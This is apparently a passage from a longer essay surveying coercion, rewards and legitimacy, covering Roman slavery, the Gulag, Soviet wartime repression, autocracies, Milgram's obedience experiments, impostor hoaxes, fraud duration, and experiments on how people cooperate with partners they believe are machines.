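According to Dari-Mattiacci, Roman masters used rewards widely between the third century BC and the third century AD. Conquest brought in educated slaves from the Greek-speaking world, and a growing commercial economy gave them complicated work to do. Some slaves became richer than senators after gaining their freedom. When conquest slowed and the economy went back to farming, masters had less reason to offer rewards.

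The rewards depended on trust, even though masters had almost complete power. A slave's savings legally belonged to his master, who could have taken them without freeing him. Slaves saved anyway, so enough masters must have kept their word to make saving seem worthwhile. These masters were in a better position than the new employer in Shapiro and Stiglitz's model, because a household that had freed slaves before already had a reputation.

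Most Roman slaves received little of this generosity. The writer Apuleius described some as starved, beaten and branded. Others ran away, including Cicero's librarian Dionysius. Two years later he was still free in Dalmatia, telling people that Cicero had released him.

Masters alone could not have prevented escape and revolt on a large scale. *Slavery and Involuntary Servitude*, an encyclopedia entry, argues that large slave systems need a strong state to put down rebellions and return runaways. A plantation's accounts therefore leave out some of the money and labour that coercion required, which came from taxpayers and from free people who had to serve in patrols and militias.

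Slavery in the United States ended in 1865 because the slaveholding states lost a war. It does not seem to have been about to collapse on its own. Fenoaltea tries to explain why free workers could not compete with slave gangs on the plantations. After abolition, sharecropping replaced the gangs and supervision dropped sharply. Fenoaltea infers from this that owners had been watching their slaves more closely than the slaves' skill level required.

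### The Gulag's return to rewards

The Gulag, the Soviet system of forced-labour camps, should have been an ideal place to rely on threats. Khlevnyuk's *The Scale, Structure and Trends of Development*, which covers 1930 to 1953, describes an economy of huge projects that needed many unskilled workers. The state could send prisoners to the Arctic without paying the higher wages free workers would have demanded.

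Camp managers nevertheless offered rewards. *Trading Effort for Freedom* (Ertz, 2005) examines "workday credits", which shortened the sentences of prisoners who met or exceeded the plan. If each day of meeting the plan had counted as a day and a half, for example, a prisoner could have finished a nine-year sentence in six years. Credits required no cash, but the camps would lose their most productive workers first.

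Borodkin and Ertz found that Gulag administrators combined force with material rewards and relied more on rewards over time. By the time the government gave up the camps as a major tool of industrial policy, it was paying prisoners wages. For most of the Gulag's history, though, most prisoners were unpaid, and many worked while badly fed and equipped. The shift toward rewards suggests that force alone was not getting managers the output they wanted.

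At Norilsk, above the Arctic Circle, prisoners produced metals for industry and the military. Borodkin and Ertz report that the camp's death rate was considerably lower than the Gulag average, even during the war, despite a climate that should have made it especially deadly. Managers may have taken better care of prisoners who did important work and were hard to replace, which would fit Dari-Mattiacci's argument. The camp may also have received healthier prisoners.

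The system was also short of reliable guards. Gregory's *Lenin's Brain* cites official figures for 1945 showing that 90% of the armed guards had no more than an elementary education and almost 80% had been in the job for less than a year. Only 12% belonged to the Communist Party. Guarding was unpleasant work in remote places, and few qualified people would volunteer for it without exceptional pay.

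Prisoners took advantage of weak supervision to fake work results, a practice called *tukhta*. A brigade might report more timber than it had cut. Welsh (2023) interprets this as resistance to the Gulag's methods of auditing work. The practice reduced output and left the authorities unable to trust their own figures. In our terms, the camps could get compliance, but not the honest reporting that is part of cooperation.

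The camps also served as a threat to workers outside them. VoxEU's *Stalin's No Shirking Condition* applies Shapiro and Stiglitz's model to a government that can make losing a job worse instead of paying workers more. It roughly estimates that 2 million people, almost 3% of the working population, were in the Gulag at any one time, and that just under 400,000 entered each year.

Soviet governments also punished people for missing work or leaving their jobs. Lecture slides by the political scientist Yuri Zhukov list 10.9 million sentences for absenteeism between 1940 and 1952, and 2.8 million for leaving without permission. In metallurgy, the share of workers leaving each month fell from 7% to 2% in 1940. Zhukov notes that turnover rebounded after the war, but his 1947 figure for metallurgy, 36% a year, is about 3% a month, less than half the rate before the crackdown. In construction, 64%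 of workers left in 1947, so even millions of convictions did not stop people from moving to other jobs.

### Volunteers who would not go

Soldiers have to risk their lives where commanders often can't see them. Levi studied how people responded to wartime recruitment when they could refuse and doubted the authority asking them. French-speaking Canadians thought the federal government had broken its promises on bilingual education. They also feared, with good reason, that officers would give orders only in English. When the government moved to conscript them, they objected that it had the right to do so only if Canada was invaded.

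Working-class Australians also resisted in the First World War, and Australia twice voted against conscription for service overseas. Both countries still sent large armies to the front because other groups volunteered. A government can manage without the consent of one part of the population if it has enough from the rest.

Levi recognises that a man may stay at home for other reasons, such as laziness or not having heard of the recruiting drive. She therefore looked at each community's newspaper editorials and sermons to see what people were saying about the war. This evidence makes it more plausible that French Canadians had lost trust in the government, although it can't establish any individual's motive.

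### Soviet soldiers from places with many arrests

In 1941 Stalin's government had to ask people it had recently terrorised to defend it. *Fighting for Tyranny* (Rozenas, Talibova and Zhukov, 2022) uses the records of more than 11 million soldiers to study how the terror affected the way they fought. It measures a soldier's exposure to repression by the number of political arrests within ten kilometres of his birthplace.

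In their model, repression makes people less willing to fight for the state and more afraid of what will happen if they don't. Suppose an order calls for an effort of 10. Without repression, a reluctant soldier would give 2 and a keen one 14. If repression lowers each soldier's own willingness by 1, the reluctant soldier would like to give 1, but he also expects a penalty that grows with the gap between his effort and the order. If he minds exceeding his preferred effort as much as falling short of the order, he will settle halfway, at 5.5. The keen soldier drops to 13, because he is still doing more than the order requires and has no penalty to fear.

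Rozenas and colleagues tested this by comparing soldiers born within the same 25-kilometre square and, separately, soldiers born on either side of regional borders where one region had many more arrests than the other. The table shows the estimated difference, in percentage points, between having no arrests nearby and having 32.

| What happened to the soldier | Share of all soldiers | Difference within the same square | Difference across borders |
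|---|---|---|---|
| The enemy killed or wounded him | 21.4% | 1.8 higher | 6.3 higher |
| He went missing, became a prisoner, deserted or was punished for misconduct | 25.6% | 0.4 lower | 1.8 lower |
| He received a medal for bravery | 17.9% | 0.7 lower | 3.1 lower |

The results for casualties and medals are statistically strong. The result for the combined measure of flight meets only a looser statistical standard, although the evidence for a fall in the number of missing soldiers is stronger. On balance, the evidence supports the idea that repression made soldiers more obedient but reduced their initiative, although the reduction in flight was small.

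The categories are also imperfect. A soldier whose unit was surrounded might be captured without trying to escape the fighting, and some of the missing had died in battle. Soviet officers preferred to report captured men as missing because Stalin treated surrender as treason. Rozenas and colleagues checked their interpretation against the results of battles. Units with fewer missing soldiers and more medals were more likely to gain ground, which suggests that the records partly reflect how hard people fought.

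Rozenas and colleagues can't rule out that commanders discriminated against soldiers from heavily repressed places by giving them more dangerous tasks and fewer medals, but discrimination explains the results less well than fear does. The commanders' files did not show how many of a soldier's neighbours the secret police had arrested, and the pattern also appeared among soldiers serving in the same unit at the same time.

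Fear of the state makes people obey only while they expect the state to be able to punish them. *What Are We Fighting for?* (2014) describes soldiers who deserted as the Germans broke through in the summer of 1941, some of them complaining that the Bolsheviks had "sucked our blood for twenty-five years". In August Stalin issued an order allowing the arrest of surrendering soldiers' families. After the Germans captured Stalin's son, the authorities sent the son's wife to a labour camp.

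### The men behind the front line

Zhukov later studied violence by armies against their own soldiers. In *Fratricidal Coercion in Modern War*, Lyall and Zhukov (2025) measured the threat of such violence by the number of secret-police officers in each Soviet division. These officers could detain and punish deserters without trial, and they commanded "blocking" companies that stopped soldiers from retreating.

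Divisions with twice as many secret police officers had about two fewer missing soldiers and three more deaths in an average month, and they awarded fewer medals. The secret police sent more officers to units where they expected more desertion, so the comparison may understate how many soldiers the officers kept from deserting.

Two divisions that fought side by side near Leningrad in the autumn of 1941 were similar in size, equipment and chain of command, but the 168th had 57 secret-police officers and the 90th had one. Of the cases in the 168th's records for October, 3.7% were captured soldiers and 33.9% were dead. In the 90th's records, 20.2% were captured and 18.9% were dead. The 168th counterattacked repeatedly, while the 90th counterattacked only once in about six weeks. On 10 October the 90th's leaders reported having only 600 soldiers available for duty.

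The 90th did win more medals, but Lyall and Zhukov point out that many of its soldiers were fighting to save themselves. Coercion had a military use here. An army about to dissolve may need soldiers who stay where they are more than it needs soldiers who show initiative.

The record of forcing soldiers to fight is worse over a whole war. Lyall and Zhukov examined 526 land battles in 75 wars between 1939 and 2011. Armies with blocking units, which used threats to stop their own soldiers from retreating, had fewer soldiers go missing, but they suffered more casualties and inflicted fewer for each one they took. Among countries that used such units, 27.8% won their wars and 42% lost, compared with 37.3% and 30% among those that did not. Armies that are already losing may be more likely to threaten their own soldiers, so these figures don't prove that the threats caused defeat.

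The Soviet army needed few officers to do this, on average one for every 1,376 troops. Blocking companies made up of ordinary soldiers did much of the rest, so the army was partly guarding itself, like commanders who each obey because they expect the others to arrest them if they don't.

### Autocrats who bought, frightened or misled people

Gerschewski divided the sources of stability in autocracies into three in *The Three Pillars of Stability* (2013). *Legitimation* is the effort to win people's support through an ideology or good results such as rising incomes. *Repression* ranges from shooting protesters to quietly denying a critic's children a place at university. *Co-optation* means tying important people to the regime with offices, contracts or seats in a parliament. These correspond roughly to legitimacy, coerced compliance and purchased compliance.

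The scheme has no separate category for deception, which is central to *Spin Dictators* (2022), by the economist Sergei Guriev and the political scientist Daniel Treisman. The book argues that many recent autocrats have replaced open violence with control of information. These rulers hold elections, tolerate a few critical newspapers with small audiences, and persuade most people that they are competent. They still use force but try to hide it, because too much visible repression would suggest that they had something to fear.

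In one formal model, ordinary citizens can't directly see how competent a ruler is, but a small informed elite can. The ruler has to bribe or censor the elite to keep them from telling everyone else. An incompetent ruler may survive if the economy does well enough, but a bad enough slump will contradict his propaganda. Long-running financial frauds are similarly at risk of exposure when too many investors ask for their money at once.

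Alberto Fujimori's Peru shows how such a government can end. His government relied on people who knew the truth staying quiet. His intelligence chief, Vladimiro Montesinos, paid off politicians, judges and the owners of television stations, and recorded many of the payments on video. One of these recordings became evidence against the government when a television channel broadcast it in September 2000. Fujimori lost office about two months later, after ten years in power.

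Autocracies with a broad base of insiders seem to last longest. The political scientist Barbara Geddes reported in 1999 that military regimes had lasted about nine years on average, regimes built around one person about 15, and single-party regimes more than 20. A party can offer careers to thousands of people, which gives them a reason to wait their turn. Longer survival may also make it easier to build a party, so parties may not explain the whole difference.

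These figures are for whole regimes, while the earlier count of violent and irregular exits was of individual leaders. A party can remove its leader and stay in power.

Some governments with little apparent legitimacy have lasted much longer than any of these averages. GSDRC calls the evidence on whether such governments are unstable "mixed" and gives Algeria and North Korea as examples of states whose coercion may prevent any wide challenge. Some theorists argue that a government which spends heavily on control has less left for governing well and is more likely to collapse eventually, but GSDRC finds this unproven. Predicting North Korea's eventual collapse is also of little use without a date, since the state has existed since 1948.

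It is also hard to know what people in such countries believe. Levi cites the economist Timur Kuran's argument that we learn how legitimate a regime was only when people are overthrowing it. Until then, subjects who fear the government may look the same as those who accept it.

### Coercers who left no records

Historians know much more about coercers who succeeded than about those who failed. A warlord whose men deserted him after a month probably left no records. Rome and the Soviet Union survived long enough to keep them, so they make coercion look more reliable than it is. Lyall and Zhukov's data partly avoid this bias because they include armies that lost wars. Armies that used coercion did worse in those data, though perhaps because they were already in trouble.

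Legitimate governments that failed early are also missing from the historical record. To compare legitimate rule fairly with rule without consent, we would need to know how many people attempted each, and nobody has that count.

The coercive systems that lasted all had an inner group with some reason besides fear to support them. Roman masters had laws that other free citizens accepted, and American planters had neighbours and governments that wanted slavery to continue. The Gulag's guards are a partial exception, since most were poorly educated newcomers with no obvious commitment to the system. But they answered to officials whose careers depended on it. This fits Hume's view that a ruler must lead his own soldiers by their opinion.

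This evidence is weaker than it looks, because any large organisation contains some people who benefit from it, so a historian can nearly always find an inner group after the fact. A better test would compare systems in which the inner group was well paid or convinced with similar systems in which it was not. Geddes's work on party regimes comes closest to this, but she could not assign countries to regimes at random.

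### Foreigners who won acceptance

A foreign ruler starts without shared customs or an accepted path to office. Michael Hechter argues in *Alien Rule* (2013) that people can still come to accept one who governs fairly and effectively. He thinks people usually resent foreign rulers more for exploiting them than for being foreign.

One of his main cases is the Chinese Maritime Customs Service. Rebels seized Shanghai in 1853, and its customs house stopped working. The following year, foreign consuls arranged for foreigners to collect the duties for the Chinese government. Robert Hart, an Ulsterman, ran the service from 1863 to 1911. It became known for honest accounts and well-paid staff, and it also took on lighthouses and a postal service. It outlasted the dynasty it first served and survived on the mainland until 1949.

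Robert Hart, who led the Chinese Maritime Customs Service, told his staff that they worked for China, and the government in Beijing received revenue that its own officials had often failed to deliver. But Western powers had used war to impose the treaties that kept China's tariffs low, and foreigners held nearly all the senior posts for most of the service's history. The government may therefore have accepted the arrangement partly because it judged that refusing would be unsafe. Its acceptance is also weak evidence of what Chinese merchants or the wider public thought.

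Hechter and his colleagues also compared Japan's rule over Taiwan and Korea. Koreans resisted more, which the researchers connect with less fair government and with local elites losing authority and opportunities. Here again, it mattered whether local elites had something to gain. The two societies also differed in many other ways, including Korea's long history as a state of its own.

Levi's doubt that good services are enough to earn legitimacy applies to foreign rulers too. She cites research on developing countries in which badly served rural people often trusted the government more than people who had received fairly good services. Their expectations seemed to matter more than the services themselves. A foreign administration that builds clinics may therefore raise expectations faster than it can meet them.

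Fair treatment can also turn a powerful group against a government. Levi mentions the American South after the Civil War, where the national government "was perceived as an alien ruler" and the Ku Klux Klan used violence to enforce its own values. Many white Southerners rejected federal authority because it protected the rights of people they had enslaved, so treating everybody equally could not have won them over.

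## Obedience experiments, hoaxes and fraud

A foreign ruler has to win over people who know he is a stranger, whereas an impostor claims a position that his victims already accept. For ten minutes, the man who rang the warehouse clerk exploited her respect for regional directors, which her employer had built up over several years. Much deception works this way, but romance fraud, for example, relies on affection, and a bogus investment relies on the hope of profit.

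### Milgram's volunteers

In the early 1960s, the psychologist Stanley Milgram tested how far people would go in obeying an authority they accepted, and he had to deceive them to do it. His *The Perils of Obedience* describes how volunteers came to Yale University for what they thought was a study of memory. Each played a "teacher" who was told to give another man an electric shock for each mistake, starting at 15 volts and rising to 450. The other man was an actor and received no shocks. He grunted at 75 volts, demanded to be let out at 150, screamed at 285 and soon afterwards fell silent. If the teacher hesitated, an experimenter told him to continue.

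Psychiatrists had predicted that about one person in a thousand would give the strongest shock, but 25 of the 40 volunteers did. The experimenter could not punish anyone for refusing or offer anything for continuing, so *pF* in the deterrence formula was zero. Whatever kept the volunteers going had to outweigh their distress at hurting somebody.

Milgram ran 23 versions of the experiment. *Meta-Milgram* (Haslam, Loughnan and Perry, 2014) combined the 21 versions in which obedience meant going up to 450 volts, and found that 43.6% of the 740 volunteers did so. The versions below are the most useful for judging what an impostor would need.

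| Version | Volunteers who went to 450 volts |
|---|---|
| Experimenter in the room, learner cries out | 25 of 40 |
| Experimenter leaves and can be reached only by telephone | 9 of 40 |
| Experimenter leaves recorded instructions | 15 of 40 |
| Experimenter leaves another "volunteer" (an actor) in charge of the shock level | 11 of 20 |
| The other "volunteer" only suggests higher shocks | 4 of 20 |
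| Volunteer chooses the shock level himself | 1 of 40 |
| At Yale, learner mentions heart trouble | 26 of 40 |
| The same, with different actors | 20 of 40 |
| The same, in a dingy office in Bridgeport | 19 of 40 |

Full obedience fell by almost two-thirds once the experimenter had left the room. Milgram reported elsewhere that some volunteers told the experimenter over the telephone that they were raising the voltage when they were pressing the lowest switch. This let them avoid both hurting the learner and arguing with the experimenter, which they could not have done with him sitting behind them.

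An ordinary person got 11 of 20 people to obey when he had the experimenter's authority behind him, but only 4 of 20 when he didn't. This looks like good evidence that authority can be borrowed, but Haslam and colleagues offer another explanation: the man without the experimenter's authority only made suggestions, and few people in any version went to 450 volts without firm orders. Their analysis also linked "illegitimate" authority with more obedience, although they suspect a statistical artefact. They counted the man left in charge as illegitimate, which is doubtful because the experimenter had appointed him.

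The Bridgeport result is weaker than its reputation suggests. Teaching materials such as JoVE's *Milgram's Obedience to Authority* cite it as a case of obedience falling with the experimenter's authority. But six fewer volunteers out of 40 obeyed when Milgram stayed at Yale and changed only the actors, and seven fewer obeyed when he moved to Bridgeport. Haslam and colleagues found no reliable effect of the site. An impostor may therefore not need an impressive building, as long as he seems to hold the right position.

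Some of Milgram's volunteers doubted that the shocks were real, and tape recordings show that the experimenter often pressed participants harder than his script allowed. *Manufacturing Pessimism*, a critique of famous psychology experiments, adds that Milgram adjusted the procedure in advance to get high rates of obedience. So we can't use the figure of 25 in 40 to estimate how many people would obey a harmful order in ordinary life.

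Later work suggests that the basic result is not just a product of Milgram's methods. Ethics committees no longer allow the full procedure, but Doliński, Grzyb and colleagues (2017), in *Would You Deliver an Electric Shock in 2015?*, used a shortened version in Poland and found similarly high obedience. *A novel experimental approach to study disobedience to authority* reports that in its author's earlier experiments, only 27 of about 800 volunteers refused orders to give real, though much milder, shocks. The rank of the person giving the orders may matter more than who that person is. *Female leaders command equal obedience in a modern replication* (Petrova, 2026) describes an experiment in which people obeyed a woman in authority as readily as a man.

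### Why the volunteers continued

Milgram thought that people who obey come to see themselves as instruments of somebody else's wishes, a condition he called the *agentic state*. In this state, they judge themselves by how well they carry out the task and leave responsibility for its effects to the person in charge. One volunteer, whom Milgram calls Fred Prozi, protested that he was not going to kill the man in the next room. He then asked whether the experimenter accepted all responsibility. The experimenter said he did, and Prozi went on to 450 volts.

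Alexander Haslam (not the Nick Haslam of *Meta-Milgram*) and Stephen Reicher think the volunteers were more willing than this. In *Contesting the “Nature” Of Conformity* (2012), they argue that people continued because they identified with the scientific purpose and believed they were contributing to something good. They point out that volunteers who hesitated tended to go on if the experimenter said that the experiment required it, but typically refused if he told them they had no choice. If the volunteers had become mere instruments, the direct order should have worked best.

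They also asked people to read descriptions of the versions of Milgram's experiment and estimate how strongly a volunteer would identify with the experimenter in each. Obedience was higher in the versions with higher estimates. But Milgram never measured identification, and *Shock Treatment*, a later paper on the same theory, acknowledges that these estimates were made after the fact. Birney, Reicher and colleagues (2022) tested the theory more directly online in *Engaged followership and toxic science*. They told some people that an unpleasant task would advance neuroscience and others that it would advance social science. The neuroscience group did more of it in the first two studies, but not in the third.

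Tomasz Grzyb and Dariusz Dolinski, who have run many of the recent Polish experiments, reject this theory. In *Becoming a teacher can reduce obedience compared to being solely an examiner* (2025), they object that believers in a cause would not have needed so much prompting or shown so much distress. In one of the versions where volunteers obeyed most, the people making the estimates thought a volunteer would identify more with the learner than with the experimenter. Volunteers who later said they acted for science may also have been protecting their self-respect.

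Grzyb and Dolinski defend the agentic state against the argument about direct orders. They say that a polite request from a superior can sound like an order, and that telling volunteers "you have no choice" contradicted an earlier promise that they could leave at any time. But they also report that when Milgram asked volunteers to divide up responsibility for the learner's suffering, the fully obedient ones gave the experimenter only slightly more than they gave themselves, which fits poorly with his theory.

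Dolinski and Grzyb's own experiments fit a simpler account, in which a volunteer wants neither to hurt the learner nor to disappoint the experimenter but has to do one or the other. They tested four groups of 40 people and found that obedience rose when the experimenter was in the room and fell when the learner was. Other researchers have sorted Milgram's versions of the experiment by whether a volunteer had to confront the experimenter to stop. On average, about 55% of people went to the end in the versions that required a confrontation, compared with 11% in the others.

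If Haslam and Reicher are right, a deceiver needs a cause his victims believe in, whereas on Milgram's account he needs only a position that seems to take responsibility off them. Grzyb, Doliński and colleagues (2025), in *Doubting the power of prestige*, presented the same shocks to some volunteers as science and to others as a marketing test, and obedience hardly differed. Holding the sessions at a university also made no significant difference. These results count against identification with science in particular, though volunteers might still identify with the person running the session or feel bound by having agreed to take part.

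In the Polish experiments on teaching, an actor of about 50 played the psychology professor. In the standard version, 36 of the 40 participants pressed every switch up to 150 volts, where the session stopped. They obeyed the actor because they took him for a professor and were used to real ones.

### A doctor whom the nurses had never met

People also obey orders given by telephone, so fear of confrontation cannot be the only reason for obedience. In a study published in 1966 by the psychiatrist Charles Hofling and his colleagues, a man calling himself Dr Smith rang 22 nurses on duty in American hospitals and told each to give a patient 20 milligrams of a drug called Astroten. None of the nurses knew him. The label gave 10 milligrams as the maximum daily dose, the drug was not approved for use on the ward, and hospital rules did not allow doctors to prescribe by telephone in this way. The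 capsules contained only glucose, and an observer stopped 21 of the nurses on their way to give the dose.

Hofling's team also described the situation to 12 other nurses and asked what they would do. Ten said they would not give the drug. This is a good reason to distrust surveys about obedience, including surveys about how people would respond to the police.

Steven Rank and Cardell Jacobson repeated the study in 1977 and got almost the opposite result, with only two of 18 nurses prepared to give an overdose. But they used Valium, a drug nurses knew well, had the caller give the name of a doctor on the hospital's staff, and let the nurses talk to colleagues. Nurses may also have become more willing to question doctors in the intervening decade. These differences make the two studies less contradictory than they look. A nurse who had never heard of Astroten had only the label to set against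 the doctor's word, while one who knew Valium could tell that the dose was wrong and ask a colleague whether she agreed.

Nurses also obeyed Hofling's caller far more often than volunteers obeyed Milgram's experimenter when he gave orders by telephone. Nurses took instructions from doctors every day, so a request to give medicine fell within what Barnard called the zone of indifference. Milgram's volunteers had never given anyone an electric shock, and they could hear the man they thought they were hurting.

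### The police officer on the telephone

Between the early 1990s and 2004, managers of American restaurants and shops took calls from a man who said he was a police officer investigating a theft. He told them to detain and strip-search an employee. According to press reports, there were about 70 such hoaxes in some 30 states, most at fast-food restaurants.

The best-documented call came in April 2004 to a McDonald's in Mount Washington, Kentucky. Staff held an innocent 18-year-old employee in an office for more than three hours. The assistant manager asked her fiancé to come in and watch the employee, and he sexually assaulted the employee on the caller's instructions. The call ended after a maintenance worker refused to take part. The assistant manager then phoned her boss, whom the caller had claimed to have on another line, and learned that her boss had not spoken to him. The fiancé went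 to prison. A jury acquitted the Florida man accused of making the call.

The maintenance worker's refusal had the same effect as the refusals Milgram staged. When two actors posing as fellow teachers refused to go on, 36 of 40 volunteers refused too. In both cases, the deceived person learned that someone else in the same position thought the order was wrong.

The police can use force, so the managers may have obeyed partly from fear of what would happen if they hung up. The caller could do nothing to them himself, but by posing as the police he drew on both their right to give orders and their power to punish.

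We don't know how many managers hung up. A hoaxer can fail often, because he needs only one success and loses little by trying again. If 22.5% of people would obey, as in Milgram's telephone version, a hoaxer who tried ten people would have a 92% chance of at least one success. The clerk's employer needs the same woman to do as he asks every day, so he could not run a loading dock with a 22.5% rate of obedience.

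### Payments to the wrong account

In business email compromise, a criminal poses as a supplier or a senior colleague and gets an employee to send money to the wrong account. Unlike Milgram's volunteers, the employee has no reason to feel torn, because paying suppliers is her job and she thinks that is what she is doing.

The FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3) puts losses from this kind of fraud at $3 billion in 2025. Nacha's *FBI’s IC3 Finds Almost $8.5 Billion Lost to Business Email Compromise* (2025) gives the 2024 figure as close to $2.8 billion from 21,442 complaints, an average of about $130,000 each. Criminals posing as technical or customer support took another $2.1 billion in 2025, and those posing as government officials took $797.9 million.

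Those three categories, in which the criminal usually claims somebody else's position, made up about 28% of the $20.877 billion that people reported losing to online crime in 2025. Investment fraud cost more than the three together, at $8.6 billion. It attracts victims mainly with the promise of profit, although many of the people behind it also pose as brokers or advisers. Victims said AI had played a part in nearly $893 million of the losses reported in 2025, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Over $17bn Lost to Cyber Fraud in the Last Year, Warns FBI*.

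Even large companies with professional accounts departments can take a long time to notice fake invoices. Between 2013 and 2015 a Lithuanian, Evaldas Rimasauskas, posed as an Asian hardware manufacturer that did business with Google and Facebook, and the two companies sent him more than $120 million. The real manufacturer had delivered working goods for years, so an invoice in its name seemed routine. Rimasauskas later pleaded guilty, and an American judge sentenced him to five years in prison.

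### How long frauds last

The Association of Certified Fraud Examiners (ACFE) studies people who defraud their own employers. Its *Occupational Fraud 2026* covers 2,402 cases from 143 countries and territories. The median fraud lasted 12 months before anyone detected it. Employers caught a third within six months, and 5% lasted more than five years.

Most of these people really held the jobs they abused, so they were not impostors, but their cases show how much a genuine position can help conceal a lie. Frauds by ordinary employees lasted a median of eight months, those by managers 14, and those by owners and executives 23. People may be slower to question a superior, but executives can also override the controls that would catch a clerk. They are better placed to falsify a company's accounts, a type of fraud that took a median of 24 months to detect.

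Bernard Madoff's fraud lasted far longer. By his own account he began inventing his clients' investment returns in the early 1990s, though investigators have put the start earlier. He ran a real brokerage and had chaired the Nasdaq stock exchange, so he was not an impostor either. The American financial regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission, examined or investigated him several times without checking with an independent party that his trades had taken place. Madoff then used the regulator's authority as well as his own by telling prospective investors that it had looked at his business.

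We might expect a lie to fail sooner if more people have to believe it. Suppose each believer independently has a 1% chance each month of making a check that exposes it. The chance that the lie lasts *t* months with *n* believers is then 0.99 raised to the power *nt*. The lie has an even chance of lasting nearly six years with one believer, about seven months with ten, and three weeks with 100.

Madoff had about 4,800 client accounts at the end. For a fraud of that size to have a 50% chance of lasting 16 years, each client's monthly chance of exposing it would have to be less than one in a million. The number of believers therefore matters only if some of them make checks that could expose the fraud, and it can't be the most important factor.

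Madoff's clients did check on him, but the checks made him look honest. Clients who asked for money received it, paid from other clients' deposits. Clients who compared their statements found that they agreed, because his firm had made them all up. Talking to one another probably made them more confident. People who compare what they have been told can expose a liar only if he has told them conflicting things or if one of them has another source of information, like the nurses who knew the proper dose of Valium.

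The 2008 financial crisis led Madoff's clients to ask for about $7 billion, more than he could pay, and he confessed that December. Until then, none of the clients had needed to know whether their shares existed. Someone who poses as a real supplier is in a weaker position, because the real supplier will eventually ask for its money.

ACFE's figures also suggest that frauds end sooner where people have somewhere to report their suspicions. Tips exposed 43% of the cases, and more than half of the tips came from employees. The median fraud lasted 11 months in organisations with a formal way to report fraud and 17 months in those without, although organisations with one probably have better controls in other respects too. Frauds by three or more people lasted a median of 12 months, the same as frauds by one person, even though more people knew the secret.

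### Frauds that nobody counted

All of these durations come from discovered frauds. ACFE relies on cases that its members investigated, and warns that they do not represent all occupational fraud. Some undiscovered frauds are still running, and others ended undetected when the thief retired. Leaving these out makes deception look shorter-lived than it is.

Failed attempts are missing as well. An employee who deletes a false invoice or a manager who hangs up on a bogus policeman seldom has a loss to report, so deceptions that fail immediately don't lower the median. Nobody knows which gap is larger. The longest frauds are the easiest to overlook because a fraud isn't counted until it is discovered. Madoff's, for example, would not have appeared on any list of known frauds in the summer of 2008.

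## Experiments in which the partner or supervisor is a machine

Software that writes or speaks like a person can mislead people about whether they are dealing with a human. Several research teams have measured how differently people treat a partner they believe is a machine. Others have put a robot in charge of people to see whether they obey it.

### Why researchers disguise people as machines

The *machine penalty* is how much less people cooperate with a partner they believe is a machine than with one they believe is human. Researchers can't measure it just by comparing people who play a game against humans with people who play against software, because the software may play badly. A program that misses an offer to cooperate will lose its partner's goodwill, as would a human who did the same.

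Makovi, Bonnefon and colleagues (2025), in *Rewards and punishments help humans overcome biases against cooperation partners*, used only human players, so clumsy software can't explain any difference between the groups. They recruited 1,988 people in the United States online and put them in groups of four for 20 rounds of a public goods game. Some players correctly believed that their three partners were people. Others saw pictures that falsely identified their partners as machines, which the instructions described as computer programs that make decisions.

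Each round, a player received 20 tokens, worth ten cents in all, and chose how many to put into a common pot. The researchers multiplied the pot by 1.6 and divided it equally. A player who put in one token got back 0.4 and lost 0.6, while her partners gained 1.2 between them. In some versions of the game, players could then spend 4 tokens to give another player 12 or take 12 away. The table gives the 95% confidence interval for how many fewer tokens people contributed when they thought their partners were machines.

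| What players could do after each round | Machine penalty, in tokens out of 20 |
|---|---|
| See the total in the pot | 2.4 to 4.0 |
| See what each player had put in | 1.5 to 5.8 |
| See this and reward others | 2.2 to 5.9 |
| See this and punish others | 1.0 to 4.2 |
| See this and either reward or punish others | −1.5 to 2.3 |

In the simplest version, the penalty was about 3 tokens. Part of it may have come from the players' reactions to one another. Everyone in a supposed machine group had the same false belief, so if one person contributed less, the others saw a smaller pot and had a reason to contribute less too.

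Rewards and punishments each led people to contribute more, whether they thought their partners were humans or machines, but neither removed the gap between the two groups. Makovi and colleagues conclude that rewards and punishments together eliminate it. Their data support a weaker claim, because the interval for the version with both tools still includes a gap of 2.3 tokens, almost as large as the smallest plausible gap in the simplest version. People who thought their partners were machines contributed 1.8 tokens more with both tools than with only one, while people who thought their partners were human contributed about one token less. That drop may be due to chance, but it accounts for over a third of the narrowing of the gap.

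### Sanctions between equals

Makovi and colleagues looked for an explanation in how players responded to rewards. When only rewards were available, players who believed their partners were human kept their contributions steady after receiving them. Players who believed their partners were machines contributed less after two or three rewards, as if testing whether they could get the same rewards for a smaller contribution. This drop disappeared when punishment was also possible. Punishment was rare in every version, at 2% to 4% of opportunities, so the possibility of it seems to have been enough to prevent the drop.

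The researchers had not predicted this pattern. They call the explanation exploratory because they tested it on the same data in which they found the pattern. They also recruited people for different conditions on different days and treated this as random assignment, though it is slightly weaker than assigning each person at random.

Any player in this experiment could reward or punish any other, and unlike the elected monitors in Uganda, none claimed a right to direct the group. The experiment therefore can't show whether people would accept a machine as an enforcer. It does suggest that a mixture of payment and threat can get people to treat supposed machines much as they treat humans, at least for 20 rounds. The researchers gave the supposed machines the power to pay and fine people, which an AI system outside a laboratory would have to get from somebody.

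### Whether a machine has any use for money

A generous player might lose 0.6 of a token so that three other people can share 1.2. If the three partners are computer programs, it is not obvious that anyone gains. The machine penalty might then be a sensible reluctance to give when no one benefits, and have little to do with prejudice.

von Schenk, Klockmann and Köbis (2023), in *Social Preferences Toward Humans and Machines*, examined the instructions of 160 earlier studies and found that 132 never told participants what happened to the machine's earnings. They then ran an experiment with 1,198 people, of whom 899 made decisions and the rest only received money. Each decision-maker chose 30 times between an option that was better for herself and one that was better for her partner. For some, the partner had first decided whether to let them choose. The researchers varied who the partner was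 and who would get the partner's money.

| Partner, and who got the partner's money | How often people chose the less selfish option |
|---|---|
| A human, who kept it | 29.9% |
| A machine, with an uninvolved person getting the money | 24.3% |
| A machine, with its programmer getting the money | 23.5% |
| A machine, with no information about the money | 14.5% |
| A machine, which kept the money | 13.4% |
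| A machine, with nobody getting the money | 9.4% |

Sharing fell by more than half when the machine kept the money, and by more than two-thirds when nobody got it. Even the 9.4% overstates people's concern for the machine, because some of these choices increased the total payout, which people may have liked for its own sake. When the less selfish option did not increase the total payout and no human stood to gain, only 3% to 5% of people chose it. Von Schenk and colleagues attribute most of those choices to confusion or a wish to look good to the experimenter.

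When a person received the machine's earnings, sharing returned to nearly the level seen with human partners. The small remaining gap was perhaps because the machine made the person seem more remote. Whether the person had written the program made little difference. Participants who weren't told who received the earnings behaved as if the machine kept them. Von Schenk and colleagues conclude from a follow-up survey that people believe whatever suits their own interests about who gets the money.

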